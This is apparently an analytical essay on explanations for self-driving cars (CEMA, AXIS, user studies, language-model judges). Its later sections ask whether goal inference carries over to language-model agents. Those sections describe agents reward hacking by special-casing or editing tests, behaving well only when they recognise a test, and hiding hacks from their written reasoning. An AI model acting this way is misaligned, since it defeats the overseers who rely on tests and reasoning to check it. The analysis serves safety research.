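People may attribute purpose to almost anything. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research in which adults, especially when rushed, accepted purposes as explanations of inanimate processes. People also say that a car "doesn't want to start". If the habit is that general, a preference for purpose-based explanations is weak evidence that they suit self-driving cars.

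Some of the study's results fit this objection. Of the 361 answers to the prompt that asked only for a description, 138 (38%) contained a phrase that the researchers took as a sign of purpose. But the most common was "wait to", which may sometimes just describe a stationary car.

The label "self-driving" made no detectable difference to how much purpose the raters saw in an explanation or how good they thought it was. The Bayes factor for each was 0.02, meaning the data were about 50 times more probable if the label had no effect than if it had one. However, only the writers saw different labels. The raters were always asked about a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether listeners would judge the same explanation differently if it were about a human driver. It also did not compare either kind of driver with something that has no goals, such as an empty car rolling down a hill.

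Gyevnar and colleagues reply that people can find it convenient to reason as if a machine had mental states without believing that it does. This explains why people naturally describe cars in these terms, but it doesn't show whether the description is right for a particular car. Dennett's stance is useful when it helps someone predict what a system will do, and the study did not measure whether it helped people make such predictions.

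They also see the preference as a reason to build planners with explicit goals, and cite IGP2 and GOFI as examples. This reply is better because "to arrive sooner" corresponds to a reward that IGP2 calculates. It gives less support for using the same words about a neural network that has only learned to imitate human drivers.

The researchers acknowledge two risks in describing a car as if it were a person. After a crash, a company could do so to draw attention away from the car's designers. Even well-meant phrases such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could lead people to think of the car as more human than it is, with effects that are hard to predict.

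### Liked, trusted and accurate

Suppose a self-driving car's sensors miss two pedestrians at a crossing, but the car stops anyway because its map shows a stop line there. It tells its passenger, "I stopped to let the pedestrians cross." This explanation is false, but it gives a sensible purpose and matches what the passenger can see. It closely resembles an answer in HEADD, about obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe, that scored 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

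The passenger would probably like the explanation and trust the car more, but the extra trust would not be warranted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, whereas here a false sentence causes it. The passenger would also predict the car's behaviour badly, expecting it to stop for pedestrians at a crossing with no stop line.

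The study measured only the first of these outcomes, whether people like an explanation, and part of the second. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains that asking people how much they trust a system is not enough, because it doesn't show whether their trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Researchers can test this by varying the reliability and checking whether people rely on the system more when it performs better.

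Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether purpose-based explanations help people predict what a car will do. The research on simpler systems found that counterfactual explanations, the least popular kind in their study, were better than mechanistic ones at helping people predict a system's behavior. A designer who chose explanations by their ratings could therefore reject the more useful kind. Researchers could test how well explanations help people predict a car by showing them an explanation of one scene and asking what the car will do in a slightly different one.

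### Explanations that are wrong or vague

When people can see that an explanation is wrong, they think less of the car. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with three versions of the car's explanation. One was correct, one gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as saying it braked for a cyclist when the obstacle was a pedestrian, and one got both wrong. The car drove identically and correctly in all three.

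| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The fall in confidence may be rational. Calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the car may also drive badly if its explanations and driving use the same perception system, but it is little evidence of that if a separate program writes the explanations. The participants could not tell which was the case. They also saw all three versions of each scene, which probably made the errors more noticeable. Every drive had explanations, so the study does not show that a correct explanation is better than none.

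These errors were easy to spot, but the false explanation at the crossing fits everything the passenger can see. Vague explanations can also hide a car's mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three drives of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one drive, the car's explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two they were specific, with one mistake in 22 explanations on one drive and 12 mistakes in 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

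Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 2.81 with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific and mostly correct ones, and 3.93 when half were wrong. The vague explanations were worded so they would not reveal whether the car had confused a van with a bus or a pedestrian with a cyclist. One passenger took the absence of visible mistakes as a sign of competence, saying that with general words "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding" of its surroundings.

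The paper's abstract also says that hiding errors made people feel less safe, but the study's tests do not support this. Average perceived safety was 4.89 with vague explanations and 4.93 with mostly correct specific ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The same problem exists outside driving. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to overtrust systems that seem transparent, which makes them vulnerable to deceptive explanations that follow good practice. They demonstrated the problem in a user study. Designers who learn from HEADD that people like to hear about goals could use that knowledge to make a false explanation more convincing.

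### When an explanation helps

In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed they would trust a self-driving car significantly more if it could explain its actions. But they were predicting their own reactions, and the difference in trust measured in CEMA's user study was small.

An explanatory display had a much larger effect in *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study of 64 drivers who sometimes had to take control back from the car. Trust was more than 1.4 standard deviations higher with this display than with a basic one. The drivers' steering angle also deviated 58% less, though they did not take over significantly faster.

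The steadier steering is better evidence of a benefit than the rise in trust, because it is a change in the drivers' behaviour. According to the summary, the display may have worked by bringing trust to an appropriate level. The experiment could not show this, because it varied the display and the stage of the task but not the reliability of the automation. The same display might have raised trust just as much in a car that drove badly.

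Passengers may need fewer explanations. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) compared two ways of timing a car's spoken messages, using 41 people in a virtual-reality passenger seat. One version spoke immediately at every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, and their trust did not differ between the two. The researchers chose the response to each event in advance, so the study supports selective timing but not any particular software for deciding when to speak.

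The assistant that explains a car's driving may not have access to the system that drives it. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, argues that a talking assistant can sound like the driver while only guessing at the car's reasons from its behaviour, much as another passenger would. People may then rely on the assistant too much, or feel betrayed when they find out. This is a position paper with no data from passengers. Hardin proposes an experiment using assistants with different levels of access to the driving system, in which some participants would learn during the drive how much access their assistant has. Researchers would measure trust and perceived risk before and after, to see whether people care where an explanation comes from.

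## Explanations from language models that question a simulator

CEMA can only answer questions that someone has coded by hand. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) planned to use language models to extend CEMA into a system that adjusts people's trust through conversation. AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) carries out part of this plan. It accepts a question in ordinary English, and a language model runs experiments in a driving simulator before answering it.

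### How AXIS answers a question

AXIS first turns the record of the drive into text that lists each visible vehicle's positions and speeds, and names its macro actions with their start and end times. For example, a car might follow its lane until step 72, give way until step 120 and then stop, at 20 steps per second. The language model receives this text, the user's question and a list of four queries it can send to the simulator.

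| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Puts a new vehicle at a chosen place, with a chosen goal |
| remove | Takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out chosen macro actions from a chosen time |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a chosen time |

The language model picks a query and the simulator runs it. AXIS turns the result into text, including the rewards of the vehicle in question, and the language model drafts an explanation. It then either picks another query, for up to ten rounds, or replies "DONE" if it needs nothing more. It writes the final explanation from all the information it has received. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiments, most models stopped after about five rounds, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to use all ten.

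### The lane change, query by query

The paper's example is the familiar scene in which vehicle 1 cuts in front of the ego vehicle (vehicle 0) and slows down to turn right. A third car, vehicle 2, waits at the junction. After four seconds, the user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes.

| Query | Result | Conclusion in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at 2 seconds? | It was moving into the right-hand lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
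| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept to its lane from 2 seconds? | Both cars continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at 3 seconds? | It was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

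Removing vehicle 1 shows whether the ego vehicle would have changed lanes anyway, and keeping vehicle 0 in its lane shows what the lane change achieved. However, removing vehicle 1 cannot separate the effects of its cutting in and its slowing down. That would take another query, such as making vehicle 1 merge without turning off. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a car that is giving way could still affect other drivers. The language model could have tested this by removing vehicle 2.

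The simulator improved the answer in this scene. Without it, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space" for vehicle 0 to change lanes. With it, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1 and keeping up its speed, and that vehicle 2 was not the main cause.

### What AXIS drops from CEMA and what it still needs

Unlike CEMA, AXIS doesn't need a probability model of what other drivers might do, because the language model chooses which alternatives to try. It can force a simulated driver to do something that IGP2 would never have predicted.

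AXIS has no measure of how strong a cause is. Gyevnár and colleagues base it on Quillien and Lucas's theory, in which people compare many imagined possibilities, but AXIS tries only a handful, and the language model weighs the results informally. Each query also runs the simulation only once. IGP2's tree search involves random sampling, so a second run might give a different result if the decision was close. AXIS also doesn't check that the final text agrees with the simulation results.

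AXIS still needs a simulator that can start from a given moment, override a vehicle's actions and show how the other vehicles respond. As with CEMA, the explanation is only as good as those simulated responses. To use AXIS in a new setting, a developer has to define named actions, write code that turns the simulator's data into text, and specify how each query changes the simulation, according to Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues in *Supplementary Materials for Agentic Explanations via Interrogative Simulations (AXIS)*.

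### Ten scenes, five models and a judge

The researchers tested AXIS in ten simulated scenes with up to five vehicles, using a simulator based on IGP2. In five scenes everyone drove rationally, in two another driver behaved irrationally, and in three a vehicle was hidden from the ego vehicle. Each scene had one to three questions, for a total of 22.

Five language models wrote the explanations: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The paper's text names o1 instead of o4-mini, but the results and the released code's model list both have o4-mini. The results are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. Models with up to 7 billion parameters failed at the task because they copied text from their instructions instead of proposing useful changes.

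No people rated the explanations. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them in three ways:

- For *preference*, it rated from 1 to 5 whether an explanation was satisfying, complete, detailed enough and helpful for judging when to trust the car. The researchers combined these four ratings into one score.
- For *correctness*, it compared the explanation with the researchers' own account of the scene and gave a score from 1 to 5.
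- For *prediction*, it read the scene and the explanation, then chose the ego vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each.

The researchers also asked each language model to explain the scenes without the simulator, and asked the judge to make its predictions with no explanation.

### The results

In each cell, the score without the simulator comes first and the score with AXIS second.

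| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal prediction | Next-manoeuvre prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |
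| No explanation | – | – | 0.56 | 0.53 |

With no explanation, the judge identified the right goal 56% of the time. Explanations that four of the five models wrote without the simulator did not improve this rate, and GPT-4.1's improved it only slightly. Four models' explanations improved the judge's prediction of the next manoeuvre by a negligible 0.06, and Llama's made it much worse. A fluent explanation from a language model that has only read the record of a drive therefore seems to help very little with prediction.

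According to the paper's summary, AXIS improved correctness by at least 7.7% and goal prediction by 23% for four models, both relative increases. GPT-4.1's goal prediction rose from 13 of the 22 questions to 16, or by 14 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 11 to 16, a relative increase of 46%. GPT-4.1's correctness rose by 0.23 points on the five-point scale. The paper gives the range of correctness gains as 7.67% to 17.83%, but in its table DeepSeek-R1 gained about 7% and DeepSeek-V3 about 21%.

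The standard errors for the prediction scores are about 0.1. If the scores with and without the simulator were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.15, so even DeepSeek-V3's gain of 0.23 could be due to chance. Comparing the scores question by question could reduce this uncertainty, but several questions concern the same scene, and the results depend heavily on the scene. For explanations written without the simulator, the judge always got the goal wrong in one scene with a hidden vehicle and always got it right in another. The experiment is therefore closer to ten independent tests than to 22.

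The gain in goal prediction may also have a simpler explanation than better causal reasoning. The simulated runs continue until the scene ends, so they will often show where the ego vehicle is going. A language model without the simulator does not get this information. A fairer comparison would give that model one simulation of what happens next, with nothing changed.

DeepSeek-V3's results add to this doubt. Gyevnár and colleagues say it had the lowest correctness score with AXIS because it didn't use the "remove" and "whatif" queries, which test causes. But it also had the lowest score without the simulator, and the simulator improved its correctness and goal prediction more than GPT-4.1's. If it made little use of those queries, something else in the simulator's output must have helped.

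### Choosing the best round

For AXIS, the table reports the explanation from the round with the best combination of preference and correctness, rather than the final explanation, which a passenger would get. The researchers chose that round using the judge's own scores, so some of the improvement could come from picking an explanation that scored well by chance.

The preprint's appendix gives each scene's average over all rounds. Weighting these by the number of questions gives the following approximate correctness scores:

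| Model | Without the simulator | AXIS, all rounds | AXIS, selected round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 4.00 |

The gains for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 do not depend on the selection. Llama's gain almost disappears without it, and DeepSeek-R1's becomes a slight loss. The test without selection is harsh because it includes early drafts written after only one or two queries.

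The same calculation makes the goal predictions look more consistent, with the judge's accuracy over all rounds between 0.60 and 0.67 for all five models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.60, so it may have shown no gain in the main table partly because of bad luck. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mention so many causes that they "confuse" the judge. That fits DeepSeek-R1, but o4-mini is also a reasoning model, and its goal-prediction score of 0.68 was higher than Llama's.

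More rounds did not always help. In the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and base its explanation on that result alone, ignoring earlier results. Scores fell in that round and mostly recovered in the next.

The researchers also used the judge to decide what information to give the language models. They tried different combinations of inputs, such as positions, macro actions and the road layout, and measured how much each one added to the correctness score. They did this on three of the ten scenes and kept those three in the main test.

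### Irrational drivers and hidden vehicles

The researchers' own reading of the explanations was that AXIS found the main causes in the five scenes with rational drivers. It did worse when another driver behaved irrationally. In one scene, a car slows down as if to turn left, then speeds up and goes straight on, hitting the ego vehicle. When asked why the ego vehicle collided, the language models mostly discussed the ego vehicle's own actions. They never used the simulator to make another driver behave irrationally, apparently because their reasoning assumed that everyone follows the rules.

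In the scenes with hidden vehicles, the language models usually missed the hidden vehicle or assumed that every vehicle except the ego vehicle was hidden. The "add" query could have helped here. If a car has stopped for no visible reason, the language model could place an oncoming car behind the building and see whether this makes the first car stop. GOFI makes a similar comparison.

Gyevnár and colleagues blame the limitations of language models for these failures. Missing information is another possible reason. In the main experiment, they apparently didn't give the models the road description, which mentions any building that blocks the view. The models were told that there might be hidden vehicles, but may not have known where one could be. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might choose better queries.

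The judge's scores don't always match the researchers' reading. In a scene where a parked car is hidden behind another vehicle, the judge gave all of DeepSeek-V3's AXIS explanations full marks for correctness. Either DeepSeek-V3 did identify the parked car, or the judge was too lenient.

### Can a language model stand in for human raters?

Gyevnár and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) to justify using a language model as the judge. That paper repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some did so better than others.

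In a broader test, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. The researchers recommend using language models alongside user studies, not as a replacement.

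They also explain when a judge with inaccurate scores can still rank two explanations correctly. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average ratings, and ε₁ and ε₂ the amounts by which the judge's averages differ from them. The order is certain to be right if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people rate one explanation 3.5 and another 3.3. A judge that marks both down by 0.5 still ranks them correctly. But if it marks the better one down by 0.5 and the other by only 0.1, the scores become 3.0 and 3.2 and the order reverses. This is a real risk for AXIS, because both sets of explanations come from the same language models and people might rate them similarly. Kenny and colleagues also suggest starting with about 100 independent judgements, far more than 22 questions about ten scenes can supply.

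AXIS's preference scores are the least reliable. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which most passengers would not want, and the researchers had told the language models not to include raw data. They had also told Llama, whose preference score fell the most, to be brief, and *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both people and language models rated longer explanations higher. The lower preference scores for GPT-4.1 and Llama and the higher score for DeepSeek-V3 are therefore equally weak evidence of whether people would like the explanations.

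Judges seem to do better with specific questions about causes. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) covers explanations of software failures. Its language models agreed well with 12 people on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but less well on whether it was brief enough. The choice of judge still matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three language models whether acting on an explanation of a refused request would get the request approved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of the three judges gave ratings that correlated significantly with those from a user study, although the comparison was small.

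A judge may also agree with people and still be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. They then tested faithfulness directly by removing the inputs ranked most important in each explanation and measuring how much the system's output changed. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with the results, so they barely predicted how the explanations would do on the test.

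AXIS's correctness measure avoids some of this problem because the judge can compare explanations with the researchers' account. However, the account for one scene describes a lane change to the left when the ego vehicle moved right. The measure also gives higher scores to explanations that match what the researchers believe about the scene, which may not be what made IGP2 act.

Prediction is the best of the three measures because it has a right answer that doesn't depend on the judge's taste. But the judge only predicted what would happen in the scene it had just read about. The AI company Anthropic uses a harder test for explanations of language models, which checks whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour when the input changes. AXIS's simulator could supply the right answers for a similar test.

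In the 2025 preprint, Gyevnár and colleagues said that future work would compare the judge's scores with people's scores. The version published a year later still lists this as future work.

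## Does this transparency carry over to general AI systems?

The Edinburgh systems infer other drivers' goals, but the ego vehicle's goal is already known because its developers set the destination and the reward weights, which IGP2's search uses directly. With a general AI system, the unknown goal is usually the system's own. Developers train a language model on text and rewards, but the finished network contains no explicit statement of its goal. To apply the Edinburgh approach, an observer would have to infer that goal from the system's behaviour, as IGP2 does with other cars.

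This transparency should carry over fairly well to a language-model agent (a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks) if the agent has few tools, a known task and an environment that developers can rerun. It should carry over poorly to agents that do open-ended work or can tell when someone is testing them.

In Albrecht's newer work on robots, the robot is again the observer. A 2026 article in *Science Robotics*, listed on the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publications page, proposes that robots built on foundation models should model the people and robots they work with.

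### A goal that people can read

Developers can keep part of the car's advantage by writing the agent's goal down. Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2025), in *ARCANE*, do this for agents that produce files such as spreadsheets and reports. (Albrecht's affiliation on the paper is DeepFlow, in London.) A manager model questions the person who wants the work and then writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights that add up to one. A worker model receives the rubric as part of its instructions. Each criterion has a check ν that gives a score from 0 to 1, and the total is

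score = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Suppose a rubric for a programming task weights passing the supplied tests at 0.5, working on other inputs at 0.3 and leaving the test files alone at 0.2. A program that stores the expected answers gets 1, 0 and 1 on the three checks, for a total of 0.70. A general program that fails one of five tests might get 0.8, 0.9 and 1, for a total of 0.87. If the rubric left out the check on other inputs and weighted the remaining two at 0.7 and 0.3, the program with the stored answers would score higher, at 1.00 against 0.86. A person who reads the second rubric can notice the gap and fix it without retraining either model.

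The manager first learns to write rubrics by imitating example conversations and rubrics. It then learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the worker's output does well on a rubric that human experts wrote for the same task. The researchers tested the system on 44 tasks kept out of training. The table gives the average score on the experts' rubrics, where 1 is perfect.

| Guidance for the worker | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
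|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rubric from a manager trained by imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric from a manager also trained by reinforcement | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The experts' own rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Most of the learned rubrics' benefit comes from choosing between attempts. Without a rubric, the manager used its own judgement, and choosing from eight attempts gave no better results than making one. The reinforcement stage helped modestly, doing better than imitation alone on 22 tasks and worse on 19.

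Choosing between attempts by rubric is the most transparent part of the system. The scores show why one attempt beat the others, much as IGP2's scores for each macro action do, but they don't show how the worker produced any of them. A language model carries out about three quarters of the checks in the experts' rubrics, so a person can read a criterion but can't see how the model applied it.

The researchers measured readability by counting criteria and words and by inspecting the rubrics. They did not ask users whether the rubrics made sense. A simulated stakeholder answered the manager's questions. The researchers acknowledge that nothing stops the manager from learning spurious criteria, which correlate with good work but don't make it good.

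The rubric states the goal given to the agent, which may differ from the goal the agent pursues. IGP2's search can only optimize its reward, but the worker in ARCANE is a neural network that takes the rubric as input, and it could be pursuing a different goal that also scores well. To find out, someone would have to infer its goal from its behavior.

### Five premises that hold on roads

Inferring goals and explaining decisions in the Edinburgh way depends on five premises.

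| Premise | Why it roughly holds on roads |
|---|---|
| The observer can list the possible goals | A map shows the exits |
| The agent acts nearly optimally for its goal | Most drivers take efficient routes, and small errors affect every goal alike |
| The observer knows what the agent knows | Both see much of the same traffic, and a map helps to locate blind spots |
| The agent does not shape its behaviour to mislead the observer | Drivers rarely gain anything by pretending to turn |
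| The explanation comes from the process that made the decision, or from a good simulator | Developers have the record of IGP2's search and can run it again |

All five have exceptions even in traffic, such as a driver looking for an unlisted driveway. Exceptions are much more common for language-model agents.

### Listing the possible goals

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that converts dates, and its developers supply some tests. The agent may be aiming to solve the task or only to pass the tests. In an ordinary run, it writes a correct program that passes the tests, as it would with either goal.

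As an invented example, let the prior be 0.9 for solving the task and 0.1 for only passing the tests, and let the likelihood of an ordinary run be 0.8 for both. The posterior for solving the task is then

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.9

The likelihoods cancel, so the posterior equals the prior and will still be 0.9 after a thousand ordinary runs. A long record of good work is therefore no evidence of which of these two goals the agent has.

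To tell the two goals apart, a developer needs a case in which they lead to different actions. Suppose one test mistakenly checks for the wrong date. An agent whose goal is to solve the task will probably write correct code and report the faulty test, while one whose goal is only to pass the tests will probably add a special case to produce the wrong date.

| What the agent does | Likelihood if it aims to solve the task | Likelihood if it aims to pass the tests | Posterior for only passing the tests |
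|---|---|---|---|
| Writes correct code and reports the test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Adds a special case | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Something else | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

If the agent adds a special case in two such tests, the posterior probability that its goal is only to pass the tests rises to 0.96. A couple of well-chosen tests can therefore provide more evidence about the agent's goal than a thousand ordinary ones.

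Drivers heading for different exits can also share a lane for a while, but each driver's goal is clear once they take an exit. This gives researchers labelled data, which they used to train GRIT. A finished program has no equivalent label, because correct code that passes its tests looks the same whichever goal produced it.

The list of possible goals is also much harder to write. The agent could be trying to please the user, finish quickly, or pass the tests only when nobody is checking. It could also combine several of these goals or switch between them from task to task. As with IGP2, leaving out the real goal makes the remaining goals look more probable than they are.

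Developers have two advantages over a self-driving car. They can create test cases that distinguish between possible goals, while the car has to work with whatever traffic it encounters. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so evidence from one copy applies to others given similar instructions, whereas IGP2 has to start again from the prior with each new driver.

### Why behaviour alone cannot fix a goal

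The faulty test can tell the two goals apart only if the agent is reasonably competent at pursuing its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation can identify a goal without some assumption of this kind.

They divide an agent into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it. But for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

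Four accounts of an agent that writes correct code show the problem:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To solve the task | It chooses the best way to get what it wants |
| To fail at the task | It chooses the worst way to get what it wants |
| Nothing | It follows fixed rules, whatever it wants |
| To take exactly the actions it takes | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

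All four accounts predict the same actions from the agent in every possible situation, so the faulty test would not help.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest account, which is how scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity, fails here. Any full account must reproduce the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two accounts add almost nothing to such a description. The second is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. An account that people would find reasonable, with real goals and a realistic set of biases, is longer than the empty ones.

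This matters for anyone who plans to act on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that picking one compatible reward and maximising it could lead to a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the theorem fails in some contrived languages but argue that it holds in reasonable ones, although "reasonable" has no settled definition.

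A stronger reply is that a modest assumption about the planner, such as IGP2's assumption that drivers are roughly rational, rules out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply, but argue that the assumption has to come from outside the observations. They note that people must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. They also warn that treating errors as random can mislead an observer when an agent keeps making the same mistake, like the nervous driver who slows down at every junction.

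The assumption is well supported for drivers, because people have long experience of one another and recordings show where cars actually went. It has much less support for language models, because people learn to tell a slip from a habit or a deliberate choice by dealing with other people, and a language model may make different kinds of mistakes.

The theorem also concerns only behaviour, while developers also know how they trained the model and can examine its weights. Knowing the training helps them set the prior, but it often leaves the same ambiguity. For example, if they reward a coding agent whenever its tests pass, they reward both of its possible goals equally.

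ARCANE's results suggest how far an agent can fall short of a goal it knows. When the worker, a Qwen-3 model, had the experts' scoring rubric, it averaged 0.70 on a single attempt, while the best of its eight attempts averaged 0.81. Its typical attempt was therefore well below what it could do, and an observer who expected nearly optimal work might take the shortfall as a sign of some other goal. Stronger agents will have smaller shortfalls, so the assumption of nearly optimal work should become more reasonable as models improve.

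### What the agent knows and believes

A developer can save a language-model agent's instructions, the files it opened and the results of its tools. This gives an observer of the agent a great advantage over GOFI, because nobody can obtain a similar record of everything a driver has seen.

But the agent also brings knowledge from its training and forms beliefs that may not appear in the record. If it edits a test instead of fixing its code, it may only want the tests to pass, or it may want to solve the task and believe, rightly or wrongly, that the test is out of date. As with GOFI's hidden vehicles, the observer has to estimate the goal and the belief together.

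In an invented example, the prior probability that an agent only wants to pass the test is again 0.1, and there is a 0.2 chance that the agent believes the test is out of date. An agent that wants to solve the task edits the test with probability 0.6 if it believes this and 0.01 if it doesn't. An agent that only wants to pass edits it with probability 0.7 either way. After seeing the edit, an observer who considers both possible beliefs assigns a probability of 0.38 to the agent only wanting to pass. An observer who overlooks the possibility that the agent believes the test is out of date assigns 0.89.

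Investigators of real incidents face this problem. AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of such misbehaviour often depend on "what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

For example, a model that attacks a real system may have believed the target was part of a simulation. An investigator could test this by rerunning the scenario and telling the model that the target is real.

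If the model attacked just as often, a mistaken belief would be a less likely explanation, but the investigator could not rule it out, because the model might not believe the new information. An investigator can be almost certain that a driver who stops for a pedestrian has seen the pedestrian, but cannot be as sure that an agent believes a sentence in its instructions.

### When the agent can tell that someone is checking

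Road users sometimes respond to being predicted, as pedestrians do when they learn that a self-driving car always yields, but nobody selects drivers based on how IGP2 interprets their behaviour. Developers, however, select language models partly by their observed behaviour, both in training and when they test versions to decide which to release.

In the coding example, suppose the observer adds a third possible goal, passing the tests by any means but only when nobody is checking. Let the priors be 0.85 for solving the task, 0.10 for only passing the tests and 0.05 for the new goal. If an agent with the new goal recognises the faulty test as a trap, it will write correct code and report the test, just as an honest agent would. The posteriors are then about 0.93, 0.01 and 0.05. The test almost rules out the agent that aims only to pass, but the honest agent is still 17 times as probable as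 the one that hides its behaviour, and more tests of the same kind won't change that ratio.

Some models recognise when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's work on this evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. When a model behaves well in a test it recognises, an observer can't tell whether it would do the same in real use.

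Training can also hide evidence without any intent on the model's part. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the training process had access to the model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run for reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers did not intend, such as adding a special case for a test. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

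If those signs track the true number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model mentioned fell by about a tenth. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining slightly when it was increasing. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This was one small run, but it shows that an agent's behaviour can become misleading without any plan to deceive.

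The wider safety literature is less helpful on this premise than on the others. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety, and that work on present systems is too sharply divided from work on extreme future risks, because the two share many technical problems. Lack of monitoring was the second most common of the eight kinds of risk they identified, and interpretability research is one response to it.

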